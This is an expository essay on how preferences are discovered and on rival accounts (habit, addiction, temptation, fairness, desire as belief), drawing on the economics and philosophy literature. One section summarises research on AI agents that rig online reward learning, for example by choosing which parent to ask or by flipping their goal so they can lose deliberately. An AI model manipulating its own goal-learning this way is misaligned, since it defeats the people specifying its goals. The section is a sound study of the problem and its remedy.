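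In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) gave 646 online participants a similar problem. Participants had money to spend on bread and ten fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Bread was worth 65 points, and each fruit between 50 and 80. Participants saw only a rough guess of each fruit's value until they bought one, which revealed the true figure. Among those with 20 rounds, half tried everything, 58 percent found every fruit that was better than bread, and 86 percent bought nothing new in the last three rounds. Their choices had become fairly stable, but many still didn't know what they would have liked best. Stable choices are therefore poor evidence that a person has finished discovering her tastes. The experiment can't show how much real tastes need discovering, since the experimenters assigned the values and let a single purchase reveal each one.

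Delaney and colleagues also report that participants became too pessimistic. The guesses were right on average at the start. By round 20, the guesses for untried fruits were about 15 points too low, because people had tried the fruits with high guesses and left the others alone. But this conclusion treats the guesses as the participants' beliefs. A Bayesian who knew the range of true values would have adjusted a very low guess upwards. She could still have stayed wrong about particular fruits forever, but her beliefs about untried fruits would have been right on average, because she decided which fruits to leave alone using only what she already knew.

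### How expected learning shows in advance

A person who expects to learn something has a reason to keep her options open, and an observer can see this before any signal arrives. Suppose the diner must book on Monday morning for Tuesday night, and may book one restaurant or both. Booking both is worth 0.775 to her if she will try the new restaurant on Monday evening, which is more than booking either alone. If she will go to her usual place on Monday instead, booking both is worth 0.55, the same as booking only the usual one.

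The economist David Kreps built a theory on this idea in 1979. His agent ranks menus, which are sets of options to choose from later. An agent that is sure of its future tastes values a menu at the worth of its best item, so it gains nothing from the rest. Kreps required only that adding options never makes a menu worse, and that options which add nothing to one menu add nothing to any larger menu that contains it. He proved that an agent with a complete and consistent ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a list of possible later utility functions u₁, …, uₙ such that it ranks each menu A by

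V(A) = max u₁(x) + … + max uₙ(x)

where each maximum is over the items x in A. The agent behaves as if it will find out which of these utility functions is its own before it has to choose.

More than one list may fit the same choices. *Learning the Krepsian State* (Piermont, Takeoka and Teper, 2016) repeats an example by Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini, which we can restate using dishes. Two diners each expect to end up with one of three rankings, given here from best to worst.

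| | First diner | Second diner |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 | Curry, soup, salad | Curry, salad, soup |
| Possibility 2 | Soup, salad, curry | Soup, curry, salad |
| Possibility 3 | Salad, curry, soup | Salad, soup, curry |

If the best dish in each ranking is worth 3, the next 2 and the last 1, Kreps's formula gives both diners a value of 6 for a menu of any one dish, 8 for any two and 9 for all three. The two diners therefore rank the menus identically, even though they share none of their possible rankings of the dishes.

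Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved this problem in 2001 by putting lotteries on the menus. Consider a menu of three lotteries. One gives curry with a two-thirds chance and soup otherwise, another gives soup with a two-thirds chance and salad otherwise, and the last gives salad with a two-thirds chance and curry otherwise. Whatever the first diner's later ranking is, one of these lotteries gives her a two-thirds chance of her favourite dish and otherwise her second favourite. The menu is therefore worth 8 to her, as much as a choice between two dishes, but only 7 to the second diner. With lotteries, the agent's choices determine the set of possible later rankings uniquely. They still don't determine the probabilities of those rankings, just as the two holidaymakers' choices didn't.

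Piermont and colleagues use time in place of lotteries. Suppose each diner learns her ranking and then must choose one of these three-day plans: curry, curry, soup; soup, salad, soup; or curry, salad, salad. Every plan gives curry or soup on the first day, curry or salad on the second, and soup or salad on the third. For each of the first diner's possible rankings, one of the three plans gives her the better dish every day, so she gains nothing if the menu also offers curry, curry, salad. The second diner gains from the addition because she might turn out to prefer curry to salad and salad to soup, and the new plan would then be the best one for her. The method assumes that a diner's tastes don't change once she knows them.

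Preferring larger menus doesn't by itself show that an agent expects to learn. Someone who can't predict her mood on Tuesday will also want to keep her options open, even though she has nothing lasting to learn. Other people pay to have fewer options. This demand for commitment violates Kreps's first condition and needs another explanation. Kreps's agent also learns its tastes regardless of what it does in the meantime. An observer who wants to connect the wish for flexibility with learning by trying needs to see whether that wish changes with what the agent is about to try.

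### Recovering what the agent expects to learn

Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, studies an agent that ranks pairs, each consisting of something to consume today and a menu for tomorrow. The hidden state is the agent's own utility function. The agent starts with a list of functions it might turn out to have and a probability for each. Consuming c reveals the number u(c), so the agent drops every function that gives c a different value and updates the rest by Bayes' rule. It values consuming c today and choosing from menu A tomorrow at

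W(c, A) = E[ u(c) + δ × max E(u(q) | u(c)) ]

where the maximum is over the items q in A, and δ is the weight on tomorrow. With δ = 1, this formula gives the diner's 1.275 for trying the new restaurant first.

Cooke uses such pairs to define experimentation without referring to beliefs or payoffs. An agent experiments if it would choose x over y today whenever tomorrow's option is fixed, but chooses y over x when tomorrow's choice is open. The diner experiments in this sense because she would spend Monday at her usual place if Tuesday's restaurant were already fixed, but tries the new one when Tuesday is open. Sometimes an observer can identify experimentation without seeing anyone choose a menu. Cooke imagines a doctor with two depressed patients who have identical symptoms, only one of whom is likely to come back. If the doctor prescribes them different drugs, we might infer that the drug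 for the patient likely to return is partly a trial. In Cooke's model, someone who experiments with y in place of x, knowing she will face the same choice tomorrow, must think either could be better.

Choices between an uncertain item and a sure payoff reveal more. Suppose an agent thinks a dish is worth either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and will taste it before choosing between it and a sure payoff of β. If β is below 0.3, the agent expects to take the dish and values the choice at 0.5. If β is above 0.7, it expects to take the sure payoff and values the choice at β. If β is between 0.3 and 0.7, it will take the dish only if the dish turns out to be worth 0.7, so it values the choice at 0.35 + 0.5β. On a graph of this value against β, the line bends at 0.3 and 0.7, the values the agent thinks possible, and elsewhere its slope is the probability that the dish is worth less than β.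 The slopes are actual probabilities because Cooke assumes that one outcome is best and another worst under every possible utility function, which fixes the scale.

The model imposes several conditions that behaviour could violate. The most important one for distinguishing learning from other explanations is that what the agent consumes today must not affect how it ranks fixed options for tomorrow. If the diner must commit on Monday morning to one restaurant for Tuesday, her ranking of the two can't depend on where she will eat on Monday night. Someone with a habit or a taste for variety would violate this condition. Other conditions limit what the agent can learn from each item. In the simplest version, trying one item reveals nothing about another. In a more flexible version, Alice, a commuter in Cooke's example, can learn something about whether she would like Uber by riding with Lyft.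 This version requires that the agent learn at least as much about an item by consuming it as by consuming any other, and that some item be at least as informative as every other, as a sampler platter might be.

Without such restrictions, one day of trying and one of choosing can be consistent with several accounts. Suppose one diner thinks that each of three dishes is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others. A second diner is sure that either exactly two of the dishes are good or none is, and thinks the four possible cases are equally likely. For both diners, trying one dish leaves each of the others equally likely to be good or bad, so they behave alike. They differ only after trying two dishes, when the second diner knows whether the third is good.

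Longer sequences are the subject of Piermont and colleagues' main model. Their agent ranks whole trees of menus, in which each choice supplies something to consume and another menu for the next period. It learns how the things it has tried compare with one another, so the hidden state is its complete ranking of all the goods. Four of their axioms do most of the work:

- Only the set of goods already tried affects the agent's later preferences. The order and the number of times don't matter.
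- Consuming something again changes no preferences.
- Extra flexibility never hurts.
- Once the agent knows how it ranks the goods it has tried, it can say in advance what it would choose from anything else.

The last of these, which they call strategic planning, rules out learning from anything other than the experience the agent chooses. Suppose a buyer will try a Mac and a PC. Before she starts, she should be content to commit to a plan such as "an iPhone if I prefer the Mac, and an Android phone if I prefer the PC". If she would rather leave the choice of phone open even after settling which laptop she prefers, she must expect to learn about phones from something other than trying laptops. She may still want to postpone the choice until she has tried both phones, which shows that she expects to remain in some doubt about the phones after trying the laptops.

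From choices like these, Piermont and colleagues prove that an observer can recover which rankings the agent thinks possible and what it expects to learn along each path of consumption. The observer can't recover probabilities. The observer also can't tell what the agent will actually learn, since all the evidence comes from plans it makes at the start. In practice nobody will collect someone's preferences over infinite trees of menus, so the theorem is mainly useful for specifying which behaviour would count as learning by trying. That standard is demanding, because the second axiom excludes both a person who tires of curry and one who needs several meals to judge a restaurant.

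The past may also affect how well an agent can learn. In *Subjective information choice processes* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2023), an agent with a fixed utility function chooses each period what to pay attention to, within limits that depend on its earlier choices. A manager who has learned to read one kind of data can use it with little effort from then on, whereas a tired investor may have to skip a period before taking in anything new. Two investors with the same tastes, beliefs and opportunities may then respond differently to the same news because one studied hard yesterday. Fatigue is an internal state, not a belief, but it affects choices only through what the investor manages to learn. Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski prove that choices among menus can reveal these limits, except for differences that never affect how useful the available information is.

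### Choosing what to "learn"

The diner can choose only whether to find out about the new restaurant, but some agents can also choose what they will find. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that learn from people which goal to pursue while already pursuing it. It illustrates the problem with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

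A learning process, in their sense, assigns probabilities to possible reward functions R after each complete history h. They call it uninfluenceable if those probabilities come from Bayesian updating about the environment, which plays the part of the hidden state θ:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | θ) × P(θ | h)

The facts determine how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's actions only affect how much it finds out. A process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the agent's expected reward function is the same for every plan of action. The expected reward function is the average of the reward functions the agent may end up with, weighted by their probabilities.

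Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because Bayesian updating makes the expected reward function satisfy the averaging condition whatever the agent does. Cooke places the corresponding requirement on preferences, that today's meal not affect the ranking of fixed options for tomorrow.

Whether the child is learning depends on what it believes about its parents. If it is sure that they agree but unsure which career they favor, then asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

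A riggable process can make an agent accept a sure loss. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss of this kind, and that any riggable process leads to one under some reassignment of the reward functions. They also trained a simple program on a version of the problem in which both parents were certain to say "doctor". The program learned not to ask. Until it asked, it counted each career as half right, so it went straight for the banker's money.

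Their remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't influence. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the goal is already fixed and the agent can only learn what it is. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the goal itself. Defining the goal as what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on removes the incentive to do so, because nothing the agent writes can change that goal.

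An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose an agent's goal is to win at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal, so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it does, it has an even chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

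The child is in a similar position if it thinks its parents' answers are independent, with each parent equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". It then can't rig the result by choosing which parent to ask. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her would make the child certain that it should be a banker, and asking him would make it certain that it should be a doctor. No fact about the right career could then explain both answers.

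Even here, Armstrong and colleagues show that a learning account can reproduce the behaviour. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best actions. In the child's case, the hidden fact is the right goal. If the parents disagree, that goal is half the banker's reward plus half the doctor's. If both would say "banker", it is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. When the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is the banker's reward. However, neither parent would ever recommend either of these goals.

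## Habit, addiction, fairness and other rival explanations

An agent that is only learning must meet the agreement condition once its first action is fixed. It must also meet Cooke's condition, that what it does today doesn't affect how it ranks fixed options for tomorrow. Most rival explanations describe agents that violate one of these conditions.

### Habit

Pollak (1970), in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, modelled habit by subtracting a fraction of past consumption from present consumption before working out utility. Suppose a woman has $10 to spend each day, of which she spends c on coffee and y on everything else. If she spent p on coffee the day before, her utility for the day is

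log(c − 0.4p) + log(y)

For a fixed total, the sum of two logarithms is highest when the two amounts are equal. On Monday she has no habit yet, so her best choice for that day is to spend $5 on coffee and $5 on other things. On Tuesday the first $2 of coffee only satisfies her habit. She splits the remaining $8 equally, so she spends $6 on coffee and $4 on other things. If she keeps choosing this way, her daily spending on coffee will rise to $6.25 and stay there.

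Suppose she didn't foresee the habit. On Monday she would have committed to $5 of coffee for Tuesday, but on Tuesday she wants $6. She received no news about coffee in between, so on Monday she had only one possible later self, and that self disagrees with her. This violates the agreement condition, so her taste has changed.

Now suppose she foresees the habit and cares equally about the two days. If she spends c on Monday, her best plan for Tuesday is to spend 5 + 0.2c on coffee, which leaves 5 − 0.2c inside each of Tuesday's logarithms. She therefore chooses c to maximise

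log(c) + log(10 − c) + 2 log(5 − 0.2c)

She plans to spend about $3.88 on coffee on Monday and $5.78 on Tuesday. She limits her spending on Monday because Monday's coffee will make Tuesday's less satisfying, and on Tuesday she spends what she planned. She therefore meets the agreement condition but fails Cooke's. If she had to fix Tuesday's spending in advance, she would choose $6 if she were spending $5 on Monday and $5 if she were spending nothing, although she would learn nothing from Monday in either case. She has a preference over whole histories, and it involves no learning for a learning account to describe.

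The blog post *Aggregating utility across time* gives a more general reason for ranking whole sequences. If we add up a separate utility for each stage of a life, a life of eleven stages worth 1 each beats a life of one stage worth 10. If we subtract 2 from every stage, which only moves the zero of the scale, the long life totals −11 and the short one 8, so the order reverses. The post recommends giving one utility to the entire sequence, without assuming that this utility divides into a part for each stage, and using the agent's preferences at the first choice. The coffee drinker who foresees her habit chooses in this way.

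Once a habit has settled, it can be impossible to detect from behaviour alone. A woman who gives no thought to tomorrow ends up spending 62.5 percent of any daily budget on coffee. An observer who saw only this settled behaviour could explain it by the fixed utility function 0.625 log(c) + 0.375 log(y), which includes no habit. Such a function doesn't always exist. Pollak, in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (1976), worked out when one exists for one family of demand functions, and gave a counterexample to a related conjecture by the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker.

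### Addiction

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person, and should explain changes in behaviour by other means. Addiction looks like an obvious counterexample. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, built on Stigler and Becker's answer to it. In their model, utility at each moment is u(y, c, S), where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that past consumption leaves behind. Leaving aside any spending to get rid of it faster, the stock follows the rule

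change in S = c − δS

where δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption wear off.

Becker and Murphy call this "learning by doing", but the stock S isn't a belief. The consumer knows from the start how it will grow and what it will do to her, and no observation changes any probability. She weighs the good's full price, which is its market price plus the money value of its future effects. A larger stock can make another dose more attractive now, but it also raises the full price. She is potentially addicted if the attraction rises by more than the full price, so that consuming more today leads her to consume more later. This is more likely if she cares little about the future or if the stock wears off quickly, because the later harm then counts for less.

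In the model, a small difference in past consumption can lead to a large and lasting difference in later consumption. Suppose that half the stock, S, wears off each year and that the best plan for people who discount the future fairly steeply is to consume 0.6S − 1 units a year. Someone with a stock of 10 consumes 5 units, exactly the amount that wears off, so her stock stays the same. Someone who starts at 11 consumes 5.6 and loses 5.5, so her stock grows. Someone who starts at 9 consumes 4.4 and loses 4.5, so hers shrinks. Each gap from 10 widens by a tenth every year. After 20 years, the person who started at 11 consumes about 9 units a year and the person who started at 9 consumes about 1, although they have the same utility function and neither has ever been surprised.

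Both women meet the agreement condition and fail Cooke's, just as the coffee drinker with foresight does. Their tastes are stable if a taste is the function u(y, c, S), which never changes, but not if it is the ranking of today's goods, which changes whenever S does. As with the splitting of states, we can always keep the utility function fixed by putting enough of the past into it. Becker and Murphy's version is a real claim because they let the past affect utility only through a single number that decays at a steady rate, and because they derive predictions from it, such as that addicts will respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones and will end strong addictions abruptly.

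Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, added a hidden state. In their theory, the good harms some people more than others, and a person doesn't know at first how much it will harm her but learns about this by consuming it. Suppose never starting is worth 0, and consuming the good is worth 1 overall to someone who isn't prone to addiction. For someone who is prone and has started, going on is worth −4 and quitting is worth −6, so she goes on. A woman who thinks she has a 10 percent chance of being prone expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so she starts. If she put the chance at 30 percent, she would expect 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 and wouldn't start. Orphanides and Zervos likewise find that the people in most danger are those who are prone and believe that "it could not happen to them".

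If the first woman turns out to be prone, she will regret having started, although starting was the right decision given what she believed. She will also keep using the drug, because −4 is better than −6. A second woman, who has never touched the drug and learns from a medical test that she is prone, will stay away from it. The two now hold the same belief about themselves but choose differently, so belief can't explain the difference. Learning explains the decision to start and the regret, while the stock explains the decision to continue. In *Compulsive and Addictive Consumption*, Bose and Makris (2010) make the related point that once the consumer in this theory has discovered the true harm, she is in the same position as Becker and Murphy's consumer.

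Learning plays a larger role in Bose and Makris's model. Their smoker knows how smoking harms her health and how much money it costs, but she doesn't know whether it causes her cravings. Their example is an academic who smokes only to concentrate before a deadline, and whose earlier smoking may have created that need. In the model, the smoker does best to smoke when she has a craving and abstain otherwise, but she would be better off without the craving.

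A Bayesian of this kind might relapse after a single craving. Suppose a smoker has cravings on 60 percent of days, and thinks it equally likely that stopping would reduce this to 20 percent or make no difference. She stops and has a craving the next day. The probability that smoking is to blame falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25, which weakens her reason to resist. If she then smokes, it may look like weakness of will, but it could be a sensible inference from one unlucky day. Bose and Makris show more generally that failed attempts to quit and occasional use can arise as experiments, even when the smoker's plans are consistent. Still, if smoking does cause cravings, a smoker who knows this will want cigarettes more often after a week of smoking than after a year without, because she will have more cravings, which are an internal state but not a belief.

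*Myopia and Addictive Behaviour* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1998) later proposed that past consumption makes people more impatient, so history affects their choices by reducing the weight they give to the future. This again involves no learning, and people's plans remain consistent over time.

None of these theories easily explains why addicts pay to restrict themselves. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* describes people who knowingly harm themselves and often feel unable to stop without costly rehabilitation. Someone who expects to choose well tomorrow, whether as a planner with a known stock or as a learner, has no reason to pay to have fewer choices then. Bose and Makris acknowledge that addicts in Becker and Murphy's model don't look for ways to restrict themselves.

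### Temptation

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz described people whose preferences change predictably between making a plan and carrying it out. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but craves the hamburger at lunchtime. On Strotz's view she has two rankings. If she knows in the morning that she will want the hamburger whatever she hears before lunch, she breaks the agreement condition, and no learning account can fit her. A learning account could fit her if she sometimes found out at noon that the vegetarian dish was poor, because then she couldn't have known in the morning which lunch she would want.

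Willingness to pay for commitment distinguishes temptation from learning. Someone who expects to be tempted by meat might book a table at a restaurant that doesn't serve it. A learner may pay to keep her options open but would never pay to remove any.

Gul and Pesendorfer explain the same behaviour without a change of preferences. Their agent values a menu A at

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

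where both maxima are over the items on the menu. The function u ranks meals when she can commit to one, and v measures how tempting they are. Say the vegetarian meal has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 2 and v = 2. The vegetarian meal alone is worth 5 to her and the hamburger alone 2. If both are on the menu she eats the vegetarian meal, since 5 is more than 2 + 2, but resisting the hamburger costs her 2, so the menu is worth only 3. If the hamburger's v were 4 she would give in, and the menu would be worth 2, no more than the hamburger alone.

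The woman who resists temptation satisfies the agreement condition when it is applied to meals, because she planned to eat the vegetarian meal and did. Her temptation shows only in what she would pay in the morning for the shorter menu. In effect, she distinguishes a vegetarian lunch when a hamburger is available from the same lunch when it isn't, much as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying at home. Such distinctions could explain any choice, so Gul and Pesendorfer limit them with set betweenness, which requires that if the agent likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the two menus combined rank no higher than A and no lower than B.

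That may be too strict. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that it excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Someone might manage to eat a salad with crisps on the table, or with chocolate on the table, but find both together very hard to resist. She would rank the menu with both snacks below each menu with only one. Gul and Pesendorfer mention such cumulative temptation but set it aside to stay close to the standard theory.

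### Fairness

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, imagined a mother who has one treat that she can't divide between her two children, Abby and Ben. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Abby wins the toss. Ben argues that his mother ought to toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abby the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance.

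Her first preference already breaks expected utility theory. The coin's expected utility is ½u(Abby) + ½u(Ben), which can't be higher than both u(Abby) and u(Ben). It also breaks the agreement condition. Consider the plans "Abby, however the coin lands" and "Abby on heads, Ben on tails". After heads the two plans give the same result, and after tails the mother doesn't mind which child gets the treat. Under the agreement condition she should be indifferent between the plans now, but she prefers the one that uses the coin. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine prove in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with the independence axiom. Under this axiom, which is part of expected utility theory, mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportions doesn't change which of the two is preferred.

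A learner can prefer a plan that depends on a signal over every fixed choice. Suppose one of the children missed lunch, the mother doesn't know which, and the treat is worth 1 to that child and 0.4 to the other. Giving it to either Abby or Ben is worth 0.7 on average. Phoning the school first to find out who is hungry raises that to 1. Tossing a coin is still worth only 0.7, because heads is equally likely whichever child is hungry, so by Bayes' rule the result doesn't change the mother's beliefs about them.

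According to Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, the mother values the children's chances for their own sake, and a half chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as a certainty of it. Suppose a chance p is worth √p to each child. Giving the treat to Abby is then worth 1 + 0 = 1, while tossing a coin is worth 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. This also explains why the mother won't toss again. If she gave Ben a second toss whenever he lost, his overall chance would be three-quarters and Abby's one-quarter, and the total would fall to 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37.

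Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case, in which a mother can give a treat to Robbie or toss a coin between two others, with a small loss to whichever of them wins. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, no chances remain to be spread, and giving the treat to Robbie would avoid the loss. If she considers only what can still happen, she will abandon her plan. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the chances she gave the other two were a real benefit, which she would destroy by ignoring the result. We can include that benefit in the description of the outcome, so that "Abby gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "Abby gets the treat". The mother's plan and later choice then agree, and she has a preference over whole histories.

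One of their observations gives a way to recognise such a person, who will sometimes avoid free information. The mother wouldn't want to learn how the coin had landed before deciding which child had heads, because the toss would then be useless to her. A Bayesian with a fixed utility function over who gets the treat never has a reason to avoid free information.

Many real people do give Ben his second toss. In *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020), a computer assigned 10 lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, and participants then divided 10 more. The family holding the winning ticket would receive $10. If the computer had given all its tickets to one family, a participant could even out the chances by giving all of hers to the other. Participants were then told if the winning ticket was one of those they had assigned, and could revise their division. Most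 often, they evened out the overall chances at first, then split their own tickets equally once they learned that the winner was among them. If the computer had given all its tickets to one family, the equal split gave that family a 75 percent chance, counting all 20 tickets.

The news was about the draw, not either family's needs, so these participants weren't learning which family to favour, and they hadn't necessarily changed their minds. About 40 percent strictly preferred to be held to their first decision and about 30 percent preferred to stay free to revise it, but those most prone to switch were more likely to want that freedom. When participants had to give complete instructions in advance, many asked for the reallocation themselves. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a steady preference for a simple rule of equal treatment at each stage, even though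 the rule produces unequal chances overall.

### Bets with unknown odds

The coin toss gives no information about the children, but even when an agent receives relevant information, their preferences can fail to fit a learning account. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", because in each case they know the odds of the bet they prefer.

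Suppose such a person will hear, before the final choice, whether the ball is green. If it is green, the two bets in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, each pair becomes a choice between red and black. She must then either like red at least as much as black, which by the agreement condition contradicts her preference for "black or green", or like black at least as much as red, which contradicts her preference for red. The number of green balls is a hidden state and the signal bears on it, but she has no single set of probabilities to update. Bradley and Stefánsson think she isn't irrational, because learning that the ball isn't green changes which of her bets have known odds.

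### The traveller

Suppose the agent who prefers New York after Washington and Boston after Philadelphia chooses her own route, and her preference follows the route every time. She is then choosing her preference by choosing her route, like the child who chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. By the agreement condition, if she is certain to prefer New York after Washington, she must already prefer it before she leaves home, given that she will go through Washington. Likewise, she must already prefer Boston given that she will go through Philadelphia. Cooke's condition requires these two rankings to be the same, but they are opposites. So no learning account fits, however much news she picks up on the way, unless she wrongly expected that the news might point to the other city.

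The route can be informative even if it only makes a preference more likely. Perhaps in Washington she usually hears good things about New York, but sometimes she hears bad things and goes to Boston instead. The route can also be informative if somebody else chooses it. Suppose her client is equally likely to be in either city, and her employer knows which. The employer sends her through Washington nine times in ten if the client is in New York, and through Philadelphia nine times in ten if the client is in Boston. If she is sent through Washington, she gives New York a probability of 0.9, and if she is sent through Philadelphia, 0.1. Before she knew her route, she gave New York a probability of 0.5 and was indifferent. This is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, as the averaging condition requires.

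The route might also be part of the outcome. Her ticket from Washington might include New York, with an extra charge for Boston, or she might like to visit the largest city after the capital. In either case, if asked at home where she would go after Washington, she would say New York, and she would later go there. If she instead plans at home to visit Boston whichever way she travels, but being in Washington puts her in the mood for New York, her taste has changed.

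An observer could distinguish these cases by telling the traveller where the client is. A learner would then stop caring which way she came, but a traveller with a restrictive ticket would still care.

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth notes that no step leads from "New York, coming from Philadelphia" to "New York, coming from Washington", and concludes that the traveller can't prefer either to the other. That is true once she has arrived. But before she leaves home, she can choose between the two whole trips, and the extra she would pay for one measures her preference.

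The verdicts on all these cases are as follows.

| Case | Agreement condition | Does a learning account work? |
|---|---|---|
| Habit, foreseen | Met | No: preference over whole histories |
| Habit, unforeseen | Broken | No: taste change |
| Addiction, harm known | Met | No: preference over whole histories |
| Addiction, harm unknown | Met | Partly: explains starting and regret, but not continuing |
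| Temptation, given in to | Broken | No: predictable departure from a plan |
| Temptation, resisted | Met for meals | No: the agent pays for a shorter menu |
| The mother's coin | Broken, unless the toss is part of the outcome | No: the coin carries no information about the children |
| Bets with unknown odds | Broken | No: no single set of probabilities |
| Traveller who chooses her route and always follows it | Met if she planned it | No: the route is part of the outcome, or her taste changes |
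| Traveller whose employer knows where the client is | Met | Yes |

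## Whether desires can be beliefs about an unknown good

When the traveller's employer chose her route, her preference between two cities depended on an ordinary fact, her client's location. Many changes of taste don't depend on such a fact. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Blandine, who for years wanted above all to play in a band and now wants to study particle physics. To explain this change as learning, we have to say what she learned. It might be a fact about the world, such as how few bands earn a living, or about her own reactions, such as how much touring bores her.

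But even if she knew all that from the start, she may still say that she used to think music was more worthwhile than it is. The hidden state would then be a fact about what is good, and her desires would change with her beliefs about it.

### Lewis's argument

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis tried to show that desires can't follow beliefs in this way. In his opening example, your department must hire one of two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, fair-minded and cooperative. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. Here a belief seems to move you to act, but followers of David Hume hold that only desires do that. Lewis replies that your wish to hire the best candidate is also a desire, though a cold one.

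An opponent of Hume could insist that a rational person necessarily desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that "good" could also mean "such as to satisfy my considered desires". The argument therefore matters for hidden facts about our own reactions as well as about objective value.

Lewis's simpler proof comes from *Desire as Belief II* (1996). Let V(A) be the desirability of A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof has three premises:

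1. Desire as belief: V(A) = P(A is good), both before and after the agent learns anything.
2. Invariance: learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is.
3. The agent updates by Bayes' rule.

By the first two premises, learning A cannot change the agent's P(A is good), so A is never evidence about whether A is good. But even if an agent's beliefs start out this way, an ordinary piece of news can make A evidence about whether A is good.

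Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Meane will get the job and, independently, a 50% chance that it would be good if Meane did. A reliable colleague then tells you that Meane will get the job, or that it would be good if Meane did, or both. Later you hear that Meane got the job.

| | At first | After the tip | After the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, which is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
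| Meane gets the job, which isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Meane doesn't get it, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Meane doesn't get it, and it wouldn't have been good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that hiring Meane is good | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If your desire equals the probability in the bottom row, it falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when you hear of the appointment, which violates Invariance. An agent avoids this problem only if she could learn nothing from the tip, or if she is already certain whether Meane will be hired or certain whether the appointment would be good. Lewis proved the same result in 1988 with harder algebra, using evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain.

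### Which premise to give up

Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities described in full, including what is good in them. He wrote of valuing such a possibility, "We just follow the built-in hypothesis." If pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer forever, that would by hypothesis be excellent. His actual opinion of pain affects only how likely he thinks that possibility is.

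Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Invariance contradicts the decision theory Lewis was using. In that theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, the desirability of A measures how welcome the news of A would be. The desirabilities of A and of not-A, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero, which is the value of no news. Suppose surviving the day is 100 units better than dying. If you give yourself an even chance, survival has a desirability of 50 and death −50. If you are 99 percent sure of surviving, the figures are 1 and −99, and once you are certain, the desirability of survival is zero. You still care about living just as much, because the gap remains 100 and only the zero of the scale has moved. This kind of change is compatible with a learning account, which requires the utility function to be fixed only up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

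Huw Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, keeps the link between desire and belief but makes it conditional:

V(A) = P(A is good | A)

Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis divided the original thesis into this equation and the claim that the truth of A is never evidence of its goodness. Only the second part fails. In the hiring example, the probability that hiring Meane is good, given that it happens, is 1/2 in all three columns of the table.

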